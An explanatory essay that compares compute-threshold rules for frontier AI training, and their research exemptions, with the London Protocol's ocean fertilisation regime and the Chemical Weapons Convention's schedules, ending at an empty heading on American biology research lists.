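# Regulating frontier AI training as a listed activity, with exemptions for scientific research

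## What is regulated when a law lists AI training activities

A listed-activity rule imposes a duty, a permit requirement or a ban only on activities named in a list or annex. Some laws and draft treaties now regulate the development of artificial intelligence (AI) this way. The activity they list is usually a training run, meaning a computation that sets or changes an AI model's parameters, and the rule covers runs that use more than a stated amount of computation. Scientists also train models, sometimes large ones, so such a rule needs some provision for research. Older regimes for chemicals, pathogens, whales and the sea have faced the same problem, and their record provides some evidence on whether an AI version could work.

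### Training runs

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, used to compute an output from an input. During training, a computer passes data through the model, measures the error in the output, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

Developers train models in two stages. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) describes pre-training as training at massive scale on a simple task such as predicting the next word, and calls any training outside that stage "post-training". After pre-training, Llama 3 had learned a good deal about language and the world but did not yet follow instructions. Meta turned it into an assistant through several rounds of post-training on sample answers and human feedback, which also added tool use and improved its coding and reasoning. Post-training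 also includes reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and training reinforces those that score well.

Whoever drafts a list has to decide whether it covers pre-training, post-training or both. Anyone can download a published model and post-train it without doing the pre-training, so an entry that names only pre-training would not cover them. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, nonetheless recommend counting pre-training alone. They found that fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much computation as pre-training, and argued that measuring every instance would be impractical because so many downstream developers do it. A year later Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, proposed counting all computation that directly updates the final model's parameters. By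 then DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had put about a fifth of the compute for its R1 model into post-training.

### Counting the computation

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) that a run uses. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication in the number format that computers use for decimals. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures a machine's speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. Even specialists confuse the two measures. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, describe a vetoed California bill as covering models that take more than 10^26 "floating point operations per second" to train, but the bill's threshold was a total. A machine of that speed would need about a hundred billion of Nvidia's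 H100 chips.

A developer can estimate the total before training starts, from two planned quantities:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six has a simple origin, which Erben and colleagues set out. Passing one token through the model (the forward pass) takes roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the parameters (the backward pass) costs about twice as much, which adds four. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in Meta's Llama 3 family, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta pre-trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

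6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same figure. A fuller calculation that accounts for the long texts used in part of the training gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6 percent.

Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters count toward training compute. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, estimates that training Trinity Large on 17 trillion tokens took 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, because the model activates only 13 billion of its 400 billion parameters per token. If a drafter left out the word "active", the estimate would be 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, more than for Llama 3.1 405B.

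| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DatologyAI 3B | 3 billion | 1 trillion | 1.8 × 10^22 | *UberWeb* |
| Trinity Large | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 | *UberWeb* |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 | *UberWeb* |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |

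Total training compute can also be estimated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the length of the run, and the share of peak speed the chips reach, which is typically 20 to 60 percent for language models. Meta used 16,384 H100s, each rated at close to 10^15 FLOP/s. At an assumed 40 percent of peak speed, the run would have taken about 67 days. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, which is tolerable when thresholds are a factor of ten apart.

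### Why regulators reach for compute

Compute thresholds in force start as low as 10^23 FLOP, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives as one sign of a general-purpose model. Such thresholds are appealing partly because an authority can find the hardware used for training, count it and restrict access to it. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share, whereas training at scale often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a great deal of power. A few companies dominate the design and manufacture of those chips. By tracking these resources, a regulator can see which companies are scaling up their pre-training (Caputo, 2025).

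Developers know roughly how much compute a training run will use before it begins, because compute is most of what they are paying for, but nobody can test a model's capabilities until the model exists. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a final run costs about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26, assuming what they call an optimistic price and excluding staff and earlier experiments. A high threshold therefore covers well-funded organisations and excludes most academic groups, at least until computing gets cheaper.

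A compute threshold is justified only if compute is related to danger. The evidence for this starts with scaling laws, the observed regularity that models trained with more compute make smaller prediction errors. Smaller errors tend to go with greater abilities, and greater abilities with greater risk. Each of these correlations is loose, and Heim and Koessler accept that compute is therefore "only a very crude proxy for risk". They would use it as an initial filter. Developers who cross the threshold would have to notify the regulator and test their models, and the safeguards required would depend on the test results rather than the FLOP count. The European Union's Digital Services Act works similarly for websites, which must assess their risks once they reach 45 million monthly users.

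That argument supports some listed-activity rules better than others. A reporting duty that covers a harmless training run adds paperwork, whereas a ban prevents the research. Heim and Koessler therefore argue that stricter requirements call for higher thresholds, other things being equal. For the same reason, the wording of a research exemption matters far more under a ban or a permit system than under a reporting duty.

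### Activities, firms, models and uses

A law could regulate activities, firms, finished models or uses. Regulation of activities covers what someone does, such as starting a training run, whether or not it produces a usable model. Regulation of firms covers organisations that exceed some threshold, such as a level of yearly research spending, whatever they are building. Regulation of finished models covers products with certain properties. Regulation of uses covers what people do with a model, such as screening job applicants.

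A compute threshold can be used to regulate models or activities. Ball and Ramakrishnan class it as regulation of models, because training compute is a property of the resulting model. That label fits a law that requires a safety report before release, but a law that forbids anyone to begin a training run above the same threshold regulates an activity. The difference is large for scientists, because a laboratory could train a model above the threshold, study it and delete it without asking anyone under the first law, but could not begin training under the second.

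Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate firms, with a trigger such as annual spending on AI research and development. Their main evidence is o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024 and that outdid many larger ones at coding and mathematics, almost certainly without reaching the California bill's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A spending trigger would leave nearly every university outside the law, even without a research exemption. It would also leave a small, well-equipped group free to carry out the training run that worries the legislator, which is the main reason to still consider regulating activities. Koonin (2026) considers the application of AI within a country broadly feasible to regulate, but he sees verification as a central obstacle to regulating frontier development, which is what a list of training activities would cover.

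### The parts of a listed-activity regime

Under a hypothetical rule, nobody may use more than 10^25 FLOP to train a model without a permit, except for scientific research. This rule includes only some of the six things a working regime needs.

The list has one entry, a training compute threshold of 10^25, but it is unclear which computation counts toward it. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether repeated computation counts twice when a run fails midway and restarts from an earlier saved copy. They also ask whether the total includes the compute a developer uses to generate artificial training data. Different answers could put the same model above the threshold in one jurisdiction and below it in another.

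The text also includes the research exemption, in four words that do not define research. Somebody has to apply them, so the regime needs an assessor, which could be a ministry, a scientific committee or, by default, the developer. It also needs a procedure for amending the list that sets out who may change the threshold or add an entry, and how long that takes. An agency that can issue an order can make changes faster than a treaty body whose members must each ratify them. Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year. Finally, the regime needs verification, both to confirm that declared runs were as large as the developer stated and to find runs that nobody declared.

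### Lists, purposes and research

A legislator can write a general purpose criterion instead of a list, as in the control of chemical weapons. Such a rule covers everything except what people do for permitted purposes. It therefore applies to a new training method from the day of its invention, unless the method is used for a permitted purpose, whereas a list leaves the method unregulated until someone adds it.

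The nearest parallel in AI is the counting rule that Erben and colleagues propose. All computation that directly updates the final model counts towards the threshold unless it meets a stated ground for exclusion. They chose inclusion by default because no regulator can foresee the next training technique. However, the purpose of the training does not affect what counts under their rule.

The purpose of a training run is much harder to observe than the amount of compute it uses. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), companies that rent out computing power can probably tell large-scale training from the running of a finished model, and can count the compute, using data they mostly hold already. Without access to a customer's code and data, they cannot establish what data the customer trained on or whether the customer carried out a particular safety test.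 Whether the work was research is harder still to establish. A research exemption therefore requires some of the judgement that regulators had hoped to avoid by counting FLOP, and how much depends on the form of the exemption.

An exclusion places research outside the rule, with no prior review. Whether a project is excluded then depends on the definition of research, which in practice the developer applies. Erben and colleagues faced a similar problem when they considered whether safety-oriented training techniques should count towards the total. They advised against excluding them, because safety work is difficult to tell apart from capability work and a technique meant for safety can also make a model more capable.

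A size limit exempts any activity below a stated quantity, regardless of who does it or why. Every compute threshold is already a size limit, because runs below it are exempt. With a threshold of 10^23 FLOP, the 3-billion-parameter run in the table above would be unregulated, and so would an identical run by a company for a non-scientific purpose. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale compute from controls, partly to protect privacy. A size limit doesn't help scientists who study very large models and have to train one to answer their question.

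That scientist needs a permit exception, which an authority grants case by case after an assessment. The exception can cover training runs of any size, and the assessor can examine the plan instead of relying on a label. The drawbacks are delay and the discretion it gives the authority. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer typically becomes sure that a model will cross the threshold only one to three weeks before the final pre-training begins. An assessor who first hears of the project then must either decide quickly or leave an expensive cluster of chips idle.

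### Four tests

Any regime of this kind, in AI or elsewhere, has to answer four questions.

A list fails to catch a dangerous activity if it can continue under another name or just below the threshold. Compute thresholds have known weaknesses here, since a small training run can produce a capable model.

Does the law spare research? It does only if scientists can use the exemption for the experiments they need, without delays or expenses that deter them. This aim is in tension with that of the previous question, because a generous exemption can also let people avoid regulation by describing commercial or military work as science.

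Checking compliance requires different evidence for a training run's existence, size and purpose. Regulators may be able to verify a run's size well but have almost no means of establishing its purpose.

A fixed compute threshold can become too low in one respect and too high in another. The training compute of notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, according to Erben and colleagues, so a fixed threshold soon covers many more models than its drafters intended. Meanwhile, algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability, which lets developers reproduce the most worrying capabilities of earlier models with training runs below the threshold. Raising the threshold to cover fewer models would exempt more of these runs, and lowering it to catch them would cover even more models than intended.

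## Ocean fertilisation: a treaty that bans listed activities but permits research

Governments have already written one treaty rule that bans a listed activity but lets scientists apply for permission to carry it out. The activity, ocean fertilisation, is adding nutrients to seawater so that more plankton grow. Plankton in large parts of the ocean lack iron. Since the 1980s researchers have studied whether adding iron would start a bloom that takes up carbon dioxide and stores the carbon in the deep sea when the plankton die and sink. Adding iron might also cause toxic algal blooms or use up the oxygen in deep water. In 2007 an American firm called Planktos planned to spread iron near the Galápagos Islands and sell carbon credits for it.

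The question went to the states that belong to two treaties against marine pollution, the London Convention of 1972 and the stricter London Protocol of 1996, which is meant to eventually replace it. By 2024 the Convention had 87 parties and the Protocol 54. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, hosts the parties' meetings.

### The decisions of 2008 and 2010

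Both treaties control dumping, and the Protocol bans dumping anything except a few listed kinds of waste. However, placing matter in the sea for a purpose other than mere disposal is not dumping, as long as it does not conflict with the treaty's aims. A company that spreads iron to feed plankton has such a purpose, so it could claim that neither treaty applied.

According to IMO's *Ocean Fertilization under the LC/LP*, the treaties' scientific advisers gathered opinions from several oceanographic bodies. In October 2008 the parties adopted a joint resolution, LC-LP.1, agreeing that both treaties cover ocean fertilisation and that states should allow only "legitimate scientific research". The resolution treats such research as placement for a purpose other than disposal, which is an exception to the ban on dumping. Any other fertilisation project is considered contrary to the treaties' aims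 and does not qualify for the exception. The resolution is not binding, but it interprets a binding ban. It did not define legitimate research, and asked the scientific advisers for a framework to assess proposals case by case.

In May 2008 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, which include nearly every state except the United States, also asked governments to prevent ocean fertilisation, except for small-scale studies in coastal waters, until there was an adequate scientific basis and a global system of control. In October 2010 their Decision X/33 widened the request to all climate-related geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate system) that may affect biodiversity. It exempts small-scale studies in a controlled setting if scientists need specific data and have thoroughly assessed the impacts beforehand. The decision combines a size limit with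 something close to a permit exception, but it gives no figure for "small" and only invites governments to comply.

### The 2010 assessment framework

The London parties adopted their framework in the same month. Under IMO's *Resolution LC-LP.2(2010) on the Assessment Framework for Scientific Research Involving Ocean Fertilization* (2010), a national authority first checks whether a proposal is ocean fertilisation at all, meaning an activity whose "principal intention" is to stimulate the growth of plankton and other organisms at the base of the food web. Fish farming and artificial reefs fall outside the definition. The authority then applies four criteria to decide whether the proposal has "proper scientific attributes":

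- The experiment should answer questions that add to scientific knowledge. The proposers have to state their hypotheses, methods, scale, timing and location, and explain why no other method could reasonably produce the same results.
- Economic interests should not influence the design, conduct or outcome, and nobody should profit directly from the experiment. The proposers may still pay for services, and a patent may earn money later.
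- Scientific peer reviewers should examine the proposal. If it succeeds, their findings should become public along with the details of the project.
- The proposers should commit to publishing their results in peer-reviewed journals and give a date for releasing the data.

A proposal must meet all four criteria, after revision if necessary, before it moves on to an environmental assessment. Being real science is therefore required but not enough for approval.

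The environmental assessment has six parts. The first describes the project: the team, its funding, the area to be fertilised, and the amount of each substance to be added. It includes an "impact hypothesis", a short statement of the expected consequences that later measurements can contradict. The proposers then justify their choice of site, estimate where the added substance will travel, and describe what it could do to marine life. One listed effect is "nutrient robbing", in which a bloom uses up nutrients that organisms downstream need. The assessment then combines the severity of each effect with its likelihood and describes the remaining uncertainty. The last part is a plan for managing the risks, for example by avoiding certain seasons, limiting the amount of iron, or stopping if the impact hypothesis proves wrong.

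The authority may decide that the project is legitimate research and not contrary to the treaties' aims only after all these steps. It should seek consent from every country with jurisdiction or interests in the region of potential impact. If the risks or uncertainties are unacceptably high, it should reject the proposal or ask for changes. An approval covers a defined period and region and comes with monitoring conditions. Afterwards, the results go to the other parties through the treaties' secretariat. The authority can use the results to change or revoke the approval, close the site, or alter how it judges later proposals.

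Individual states grant the permission, rather than an international body. Several states may have a claim to do so, because one may have registered the ship, another may own the port where it loads the iron, and a third may control the waters. They are supposed to agree on which of them leads. If the experiment takes place within one party's jurisdiction, that party should lead.

IMO's *Assessment Framework* stresses that every experiment, however small, should go through the whole procedure, although small ones may need less information. A country that exempted experiments below a threshold of its own choosing would be acting inconsistently with the framework. A compute threshold, by contrast, exempts training runs that use less than a set amount of compute.

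### The 2013 amendment

The resolutions of 2008 and 2010 set out what states "should" do, but in October 2013 the parties to the Protocol unanimously adopted an amendment that would make the regime binding. Its main parts, set out in IMO's *Resolution LP.4(8) on the Amendment to the London Protocol* (2013), are a new article, a list and a general assessment procedure.

The new Article 6bis forbids parties to allow marine geoengineering activities listed in Annex 4, unless the activity's entry provides for a permit. The ban covers matter placed in the sea from ships, aircraft, platforms and other structures at sea, so it would not cover matter released through a pipe from the shore. Marine geoengineering is defined broadly as a deliberate intervention to manipulate natural processes in the sea that could have harmful effects, especially widespread, long-lasting or severe ones. An activity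 that meets this definition is banned only if it is also listed.

Annex 4 has a single entry, which bans all ocean fertilisation except projects that an authority has assessed as legitimate scientific research. Those projects may be "considered for a permit" but are not guaranteed one. Because each entry contains its own exemption, the parties could list another technique with a broader exemption, or with none, without rewriting Article 6bis.

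Article 6bis of the amendment prohibits only techniques listed in Annex 4, although the Protocol's existing rules on dumping may still apply to unlisted ones. *Marine geoengineering*, a page of public guidance from IMO, wrongly describes Annex 4 as a "positive list" of permitted methods. That would make every unlisted technique illegal, as unlisted waste is under the Protocol's ordinary dumping rules.

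Annex 5 sets out the general procedure for assessing listed activities. It keeps the four scientific criteria of the 2010 framework and adds two requirements: the method must be appropriate and based on the best available knowledge, and the money for the whole programme must be in place before work begins. It is stricter than that framework in places. If there is too little information to determine a project's likely effects, the authority may not consider it further. The authority must also hold a consultation before the final decision and publish its assessment and any permit at about the time it decides. It should consider advice from independent international experts, especially if the project could affect another country's waters or the high seas. The 2010 framework remains in use as the specific procedure for ocean fertilisation.

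To regulate another technique, the parties have to amend Annex 4. The 2013 resolution sets no timetable for this, but it calls for the parties to develop guidance on new listings that involves many stakeholders and is consistent with Article 21, under which they adopted the amendment itself. Under the Protocol, annexes can usually be amended faster than articles. Two-thirds of the parties present and voting can change an annex, and after 100 days the change binds every party that has not objected. But no listing can take effect under Article 6bis until that article is in force.

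### LOHAFEX and Haida Gwaii

Two projects tested the earlier decisions before the amendment existed. In January 2009 a German and Indian team left Cape Town on the research ship *Polarstern* for an iron fertilisation experiment called LOHAFEX. The London parties had adopted their resolution less than three months before and did not yet have an assessment framework. Environmental groups protested, and Germany's environment ministry argued that the experiment breached the 2008 biodiversity decision, which exempted only small studies in coastal waters. The ship was heading for the open Southern Ocean. The research ministry, which supported the expedition, suspended the fertilisation and commissioned scientific and legal reviews. It approved the experiment about two weeks later, when the team was already at sea.

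The scientists then spread roughly 20 tonnes of iron sulphate over about 300 square kilometres and followed the patch for more than five weeks. Plankton multiplied at first, but the water held too little silicon for diatoms, the algae that produce the heaviest blooms. Small crustaceans ate much of what grew, and little carbon sank. The result weakened the case for commercial fertilisation, and a ban without a research exemption would have prevented the experiment. However, the German ministry that decided whether the expedition could proceed had a stake in it and was under time pressure. A regulator of AI training could face the same pressure, because developers become sure only late that a run will cross the threshold.

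Three years later, in July 2012, the Haida Salmon Restoration Corporation spread about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate in the Pacific west of Haida Gwaii, an archipelago off the Canadian coast. That was around five times the amount used in LOHAFEX. The company, backed by a local Indigenous village, hoped to feed salmon and sell carbon credits. It also took measurements and described its work as science. Canada belonged to both treaties and the framework was nearly two years old, but the project went ahead without an assessment under the framework, where the hope of selling credits would by itself have been a reason to reject it.

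Most people learned of the project from newspapers in October. Satellites had recorded a large bloom, but nobody had used the images to stop the project. Canada's environment ministry opened an investigation, and the London parties expressed grave concern. The framework was clear on how to handle applications, but it provided no way to detect a company that did not apply. The parties adopted the amendment a year later, but it also leaves detection to national authorities.

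### Few ratifications and four more techniques

The amendment takes effect for the states that have accepted it 60 days after two-thirds of the Protocol's parties, or 36 of 54, have done so. According to IMO, nine had accepted it by 2025: Australia, Croatia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom. OSPAR (2026), the commission for the north-east Atlantic sea treaty, still counts nine and confirms that the amendment is not in force. The nine acceptances took about twelve years, and at that rate the remaining 27 would take another 36 years.

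Ratification has been slow partly because most governments had no ocean fertilisation projects to worry about, either from their own scientists or near their coasts. Some were also reluctant to take on new commitments or to spend staff time on ratification. States can get round the delay by agreeing to apply an amendment provisionally, as the parties did in 2019 for a 2009 amendment on exporting carbon dioxide for storage under the seabed. In 2023 a working group discussed doing the same for the 2013 amendment on geoengineering, but the London Convention's *Draft background paper on provisional application of the 2013 LP amendment* records that the group had not reached consensus.

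New techniques have appeared that are not on the list. In 2022 the parties decided to examine four of them. Two would store carbon, by adding alkaline substances to seawater or by sinking plant matter in the deep ocean. The other two would reflect sunlight, by covering the sea surface with reflective material or by spraying salt particles into low clouds. In 2023 the parties concluded that each could have widespread, long-lasting or severe harmful effects, and stated that activities other than legitimate research should be deferred. A year later they asked for more legal and technical analysis and, IMO reported, agreed to set up a roster of independent experts to help states assess projects.

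The 2025 meeting produced another statement, this time about the growing number of projects, including those of private companies. Shipping Australia (2025) reported that the parties would also seek to draft a resolution and continue work on the assessment frameworks. They finished part of that work at their meeting of 5 to 9 October 2026 by adopting research frameworks for ocean fertilisation, alkalinity enhancement and biomass sinking, according to an IMO statement relayed in PortNews' *IMO adopts assessment frameworks for three marine geoengineering methods* (2026). Accounts of the meeting mention no new entry in Annex 4 and no framework for either of the sunlight techniques.

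| Technique | Listed in Annex 4 | Research framework adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Ocean fertilisation | Yes, but the annex is not in force | 2010 and 2026 |
| Ocean alkalinity enhancement | No | 2026 |
| Sinking of biomass | No | 2026 |
| Reflective material on the sea surface | No | None reported |
| Marine cloud brightening | No | None reported |

For two techniques, the parties have agreed how to recognise legitimate research but have not yet listed the activity from which that research would be exempt. As the Panamanian newspaper La Prensa points out in *OMI establece nuevas reglas para evaluar proyectos de geoingeniería marina* (2026), the new frameworks are not a general licence for commercial projects. They are also not a treaty ban on such projects. It took four years to get this far, and although the amendment lets the parties add techniques one by one, they have not yet added any.

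### Model or deterrent

Some lawyers and marine scientists nevertheless recommend the regime as a model for field research on other climate technologies, including some that reflect sunlight. They value it mainly for its criteria for distinguishing research from deployment, which were new in international law. The whaling treaty was unclear enough about research that the International Court of Justice had to rule on Japan's research programme. The same criteria apply to public institutes, foundations and start-ups, which matters more as private money enters ocean carbon removal, because investors may prefer a particular result. The obligation to publish also means that governments learn about failures as well as successes.

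Critics reply that the assessment considers an experiment's risks but gives too little weight to its potential benefits to society. It makes no allowance for the damage that climate change will do in the meantime, even when an experiment could show how to remove carbon dioxide cheaply. Defenders answer that the parties recognise the value of research, and the preamble to the 2013 resolution does recall the UN General Assembly's encouragement of further study of iron fertilisation. But the environmental tests, not the preamble, decide whether a project gets a permit.

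The record is consistent with the claim that the rules deter research, but does not prove it. Scientists carried out about a dozen iron fertilisation experiments in the open ocean between 1993 and 2009, and none of comparable scale in the decade after LOHAFEX. It is hard to say how much the rules contributed to this decline, because they coincided with disappointing results and public hostility, and ship time is expensive. Regulators have had little practice as a result. To show how a national authority might use the framework, *International Governance of Ocean Iron Fertilization Research* had to rely on field trials that the research group Exploring Ocean Iron Solutions had only proposed. A ministry's approval also does not guarantee local consent. OSPAR notes that communities, including some in Cornwall, have opposed planned geoengineering trials because they thought the trials were poorly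 explained.

Article 6bis has never bound any state, so those who object that the regime has never bound anyone are right about the amendment. They are less fair to the resolutions, because in 2010 the parties agreed that fertilisation contrary to the treaties' aims "should be regarded as dumping", which they have a binding duty to control. A willing government could act on the resolutions without waiting for 36 ratifications. Germany hesitated over LOHAFEX partly because such decisions existed, although the corporation at Haida Gwaii went ahead regardless.

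### What could carry over to training runs

No published work appears to have applied this regime to AI training, so the comparison has to rely on the treaty texts and their history. The structure would transfer easily. A treaty could ban listed training activities in one article, set the compute threshold in an annex, and state for each activity whether research can get a permit. Legislators could allow research on one kind of training while banning another kind altogether.

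The order of the tests would also be useful. An assessor would first ask whether a training run is research and then, separately, whether it is safe enough. This avoids assuming that research is harmless, a mistake that an exclusion for research makes likely. The best single criterion for AI may be that applicants must explain why no other method would do. Someone who wants to train a very large model would have to explain why a smaller or existing model could not answer the research question. An assessor can examine that explanation more easily than a statement of good intentions, and the requirement discourages unnecessarily large runs.

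The bar on economic influence would be far more disruptive. Universities and public institutes carried out most ocean experiments, whereas companies pay for nearly all of the largest training runs and expect to sell the resulting models. Applied strictly, the criterion would confine the exemption to universities, public laboratories and non-profit groups, few of which can afford runs of that size. It would also exclude a company's own safety research if the trained model later became a product. A weaker version could let a company train a model for research but bar it from ever selling the model or building products from it. That would be less disruptive but harder to enforce.

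Publishing a full account of a training method may help others reproduce a dangerous model, whereas publishing measurements of plankton does not help anyone cause a harmful bloom in secret. An AI version of the treaty could require applicants to publish their findings but keep the model's parameters and some of the methods confidential. Peer reviewers would then need access to the confidential material.

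The treaty requires ocean experiments of any size to be assessed, which is feasible because they are rare. People train AI models constantly, and most of the models are tiny, so a workable AI rule would need a compute threshold that exempts small runs, with permits for research above it. It would also have to relax the rule in Annex 5 that stops a project when nobody can determine its likely effects. Developers cannot reliably predict what a new frontier model will be able to do, so an assessor who applied that rule literally would refuse many of the runs scientists hope to learn most from.

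Ocean trials are easier to detect than AI training experiments. An ocean trial needs a ship, a port and tonnes of material, and a large bloom shows up in satellite images. A data centre is also hard to hide, but from outside, a permitted experiment looks much like an unpermitted one, and both look like ordinary commercial computing. Even for ocean trials, visible evidence is not enough, since it did no good at Haida Gwaii when no authority was looking for it.

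An ocean trial is local as well, so the authority can map the region of potential impact and consult the countries inside it. A trained model has no such region, because people can use it anywhere with an internet connection, and a duty to consult affected countries would extend to the whole world. It would make more sense for an AI treaty to send applications to a common panel of experts, like the roster that the London parties agreed to set up in 2024.

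The hardest difference to overcome is how easily the activity can be repeated. A second fertilisation needs another ship, more iron and another season, and the plankton from the first are gone. If monitoring finds harm, the authority can stop the experiment and refuse the next one. After a training run the model still exists, and anyone who obtains its parameters can copy it at almost no cost and train it further for another purpose. Revoking the permit would achieve little once someone outside the laboratory had a copy, so the permit would have to specify from the start where the laboratory keeps the model, who may use it and when to delete it.

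## Lists in chemical and biological control

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in effect since 1997, also has lists, but its ban, unlike the ocean treaty's, does not depend on them. The United States has used lists of experiments to regulate risky biological research since 1976. In 2026 it dropped its main list of pathogens but kept a list of dangerous outcomes.

### A ban on purposes, with schedules beneath it

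The Chemical Weapons Convention bans its 193 member states from developing, producing, stockpiling, transferring or using chemical weapons. Article II defines a chemical weapon as any toxic chemical, or any ingredient for making one, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". This exception applies only if the types and quantities are consistent with those purposes. A toxic chemical is one that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its chemical action on life processes.

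This definition is the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, farming, medicine and research, as well as protection against chemical weapons, military uses that do not rely on toxicity, and law enforcement. Chlorine is not on any of the treaty's lists, and water companies use it legally by the tonne, but a cylinder of it dropped on a town is a chemical weapon. Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects member states, concluded that Syrian forces had dropped such cylinders. Syria lost some of its rights under the treaty for using chemical weapons and failing to comply with inspections (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*).

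The words "types and quantities" let an inspector infer purpose from physical evidence. A laboratory may hold a few grams of sarin to test gas masks, but it could not plausibly need several tonnes for that.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's three lists, called schedules, determine what governments must declare and what the OPCW routinely inspects. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as the nerve agents sarin and VX. Schedule 2 contains chemicals that pose a significant risk but have some commercial uses, usually in modest amounts. Companies must declare them above 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, which manufacturers use to make plastics and armies used as a weapon in the First World War. Companies must declare these above 30 tonnes a year. Large plants that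 make unlisted organic chemicals must also declare their output and may be inspected, because they could switch to making weapons.

### The research quantities

Schedule 1 chemicals have the tightest limits, set out in Part VI of the treaty's Verification Annex. A state may produce or keep them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Protective work includes testing masks, detectors and antidotes. These purposes are narrower than those allowed under the general criterion, and the treaty's rules vary with the amount of the chemical.

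| Amount of Schedule 1 chemicals | Where it applies | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 100 g a year | Each laboratory doing research, medical or pharmaceutical work | No declaration and no routine inspection |
| 100 g to 10 kg a year | Each larger facility doing the same kinds of work | Government approval, yearly declarations and inspection |
| Up to 10 kg a year | One additional facility per country for protective work | Government approval, yearly declarations and inspection |
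| Up to 1 tonne | The whole country, for everything held at any time and everything acquired in a year | An absolute ceiling |

A country that wants to make more than these facilities are allowed to produce has to use a "single small-scale facility", where the size of the reaction vessels is limited. The one-tonne ceiling still applies.

The 100 g rule depends on both quantity and purpose. A university chemist can synthesise a little nerve agent to study how it affects an enzyme without telling the OPCW, but a defence laboratory that makes the same amount to test a gas mask must report it. The limit marks where routine international supervision begins, not what amount is safe, since 100 g of nerve agent could kill many people. Below the limit, the ban on weapons still applies, and national law can add further requirements.

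The parties have adjusted these rules when the rules obstructed harmless work. Saxitoxin, a shellfish poison, is on Schedule 1, and laboratories need tiny samples of it to test seafood. The original treaty required 30 days' notice before any international transfer. Since a change took effect in 1999, countries can give notice at the time of transfer if they send 5 milligrams or less for medical or diagnostic purposes.

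### Novichok

Soviet chemists developed the nerve agents known as Novichok from the 1970s. Vil Mirzayanov, who had worked in the programme, revealed its existence in the early 1990s, but negotiators left the agents off the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Nobody added them for the next two decades, even after Mirzayanov published chemical structures in a memoir.

In March 2018 a Novichok agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. Both survived. Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died that July after her partner found a perfume bottle containing the agent. The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

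The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed new entries for Schedule 1 in October 2018, and Russia later made its own proposal. The member states adopted most of both proposals in November 2019. These were the first additions in the treaty's history, and they took effect in June 2020, more than two years after the attack.

The attack was illegal even though the agent was not yet listed. Murder is not a permitted purpose, so the agent was a chemical weapon regardless, and a state that kept a stock for use as a weapon already had to declare and destroy it. The delay in listing did reduce supervision of work that might have been legitimate. Until June 2020 a defence laboratory could make Novichok agents for protective research without declaring the facility under the Schedule 1 rules, and its stock did not count towards the one-tonne ceiling. Earlier listing would have made honest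 programmes more visible. It would probably not have exposed a secret one, since a government that hides a weapon can also leave it out of its declarations.

Two months after the new entries took effect, the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny was poisoned with a Novichok-type nerve agent. The OPCW reported that the substance resembled the newly listed chemicals but was not listed. The drafters had defined whole families of chemicals by structure, and this related agent still fell outside them, though the general purpose criterion again covered it.

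New chemicals may soon appear faster than any committee can list them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes how researchers reversed the objective of an AI model built for drug discovery, so that it searched for toxicity instead of avoiding it. Within hours it had produced tens of thousands of candidate molecules, including known agents and new ones. Most would need laboratory work to establish whether they could be made and how toxic they were, but a treaty that banned only listed chemicals would permit all the new ones.

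The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 relies on a criterion, with no schedules of agents and no inspectorate. It bans biological agents in types and quantities that peaceful purposes cannot justify. The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme in breach of the Convention until defectors revealed it. Wasil and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of verification and too much reliance on self-reporting. A list alone would not have fixed this, but inspectors need to know what to look for and how much of it is too much.

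### Lists of experiments in American biology

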